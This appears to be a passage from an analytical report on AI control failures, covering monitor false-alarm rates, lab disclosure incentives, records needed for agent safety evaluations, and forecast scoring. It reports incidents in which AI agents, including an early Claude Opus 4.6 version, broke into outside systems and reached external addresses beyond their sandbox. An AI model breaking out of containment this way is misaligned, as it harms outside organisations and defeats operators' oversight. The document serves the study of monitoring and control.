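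False alarms don't always make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, but this had only a minor influence on whether they evacuated for the second. However, evacuations are rare and have an obvious reason, whereas an AI monitor may raise several alarms a day.

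Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when serious incidents are rare. If two of 10,000 monthly runs would end in a break-in without intervention, a monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 102 alarms a month. About two of those alarms, or 1.8%, will be real, which is just under the threshold for a pause.

A quick check of each alarm makes the alarms more useful. If staff can clear 90% of the false alarms and wrongly clear only 10% of the real ones, about 12 alarms remain and 14% of them are real, which easily justifies pausing. If tired staff wrongly clear half of the real ones, 8% of the remaining alarms are still real. The system would seem to work well but miss more than half of the dangerous runs. A second person should therefore recheck a random sample of the dismissed alarms.

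### Why a laboratory that searches harder looks worse

Two laboratories might each have 20 near misses a year. If one finds and discloses 80% of them and the other 10%, the public will learn of 16 near misses at the first and two at the second. Customers and regulators who compare the totals will conclude that the more careful laboratory is eight times as dangerous.

Punishing companies for incidents that outsiders discover would help only if outsiders discovered enough of them. If outsiders find 5% of the incidents that a company hides, the penalty for hiding one must be at least 20 times what the company would lose by disclosing it. The actual discovery rate may be low, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion.

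Protecting laboratories that disclose incidents, as aviation protects pilots who report them, is probably more practical. A regulator could also require every laboratory to search for incidents in the same way, so that no company gains by searching less thoroughly, and have outsiders plant known cases to check whether the searches find them. Comparisons between laboratories should show the share of planted cases each one found beside its number of incidents.

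### The records that would make the next burst readable

Most of the uncertainty about the summer of 2026 comes from information that laboratories did not record or publish. The following records would resolve much of it:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Number and length of runs, and how many could reach the internet | Whether near misses rose faster than activity |
| Dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure | Whether incidents happened together or only surfaced together |
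| Which logs staff searched, how, and from which months | Whether the search was equally thorough in each period |
| Blocked attempts as well as successful ones | Whether agents tried more often or barriers became weaker |
| Whether the task was possible, and whether the agent tried to stop | Whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour |

Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that none recorded everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up over a run. Only 23 even partly separated blocked attempts from successful ones. In 79, Bouke could not distinguish agents that failed a task from agents that ran out of time or steps. The evaluation that came closest published 840 complete runs, including blocked attempts, but did not record whether agents chose to stop.

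If an evaluation didn't mention a distinction, Bouke counted it as absent, so some researchers may have better records than they published. The audit also favours the data that Bouke's model requires. But the missing details can matter a great deal. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January tried to give up seven more times after its abort command failed. A record that listed only the break-in would have grouped this model with models that never tried to stop.

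Blocked attempts can also provide an early warning. OpenAI's timeline includes three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service on July 6, two days before agents succeeded. The timeline doesn't show who made them. If agents made them, they were a sign that the repair had not changed the agents' behaviour.

### Scoring the forecasts afterwards

Forecasters should save each forecast with its date, its definitions and the weight they gave each explanation. Otherwise, they may later remember having been more certain than they were. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

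It will take a long time to learn much from scoring forecasts of control failures. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a failure each year and another gives 10%, about 24 years would have to pass without a failure before the evidence favoured the first by ten to one. Forecasts of near misses can be tested much sooner. In the worked example, the leading explanation alone gave a 0.3% chance of 20 or more near misses in three months, while the average over all four explanations gave 7%. If a thorough search later found that many, the averaged forecast would have given the outcome about 23 times the probability that the leading explanation did.

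A laboratory can score forecasts of incident reports as soon as the forecast period ends, but forecasts of the incidents themselves need a provisional score and a later one, after incidents from that period have had time to surface. The estimates behind a forecast, such as how many repeat incidents a repair would prevent, are also worth scoring.

A laboratory should judge its decisions to pause separately from what happened next. If it pauses whenever there is a 4% chance of preventing a failure, about 24 of every 25 pauses will prevent nothing, but each could still have been the right decision. To check whether 4% was realistic, the laboratory could continue some of the stopped runs in a sealed simulation and see how many end in a break-in.
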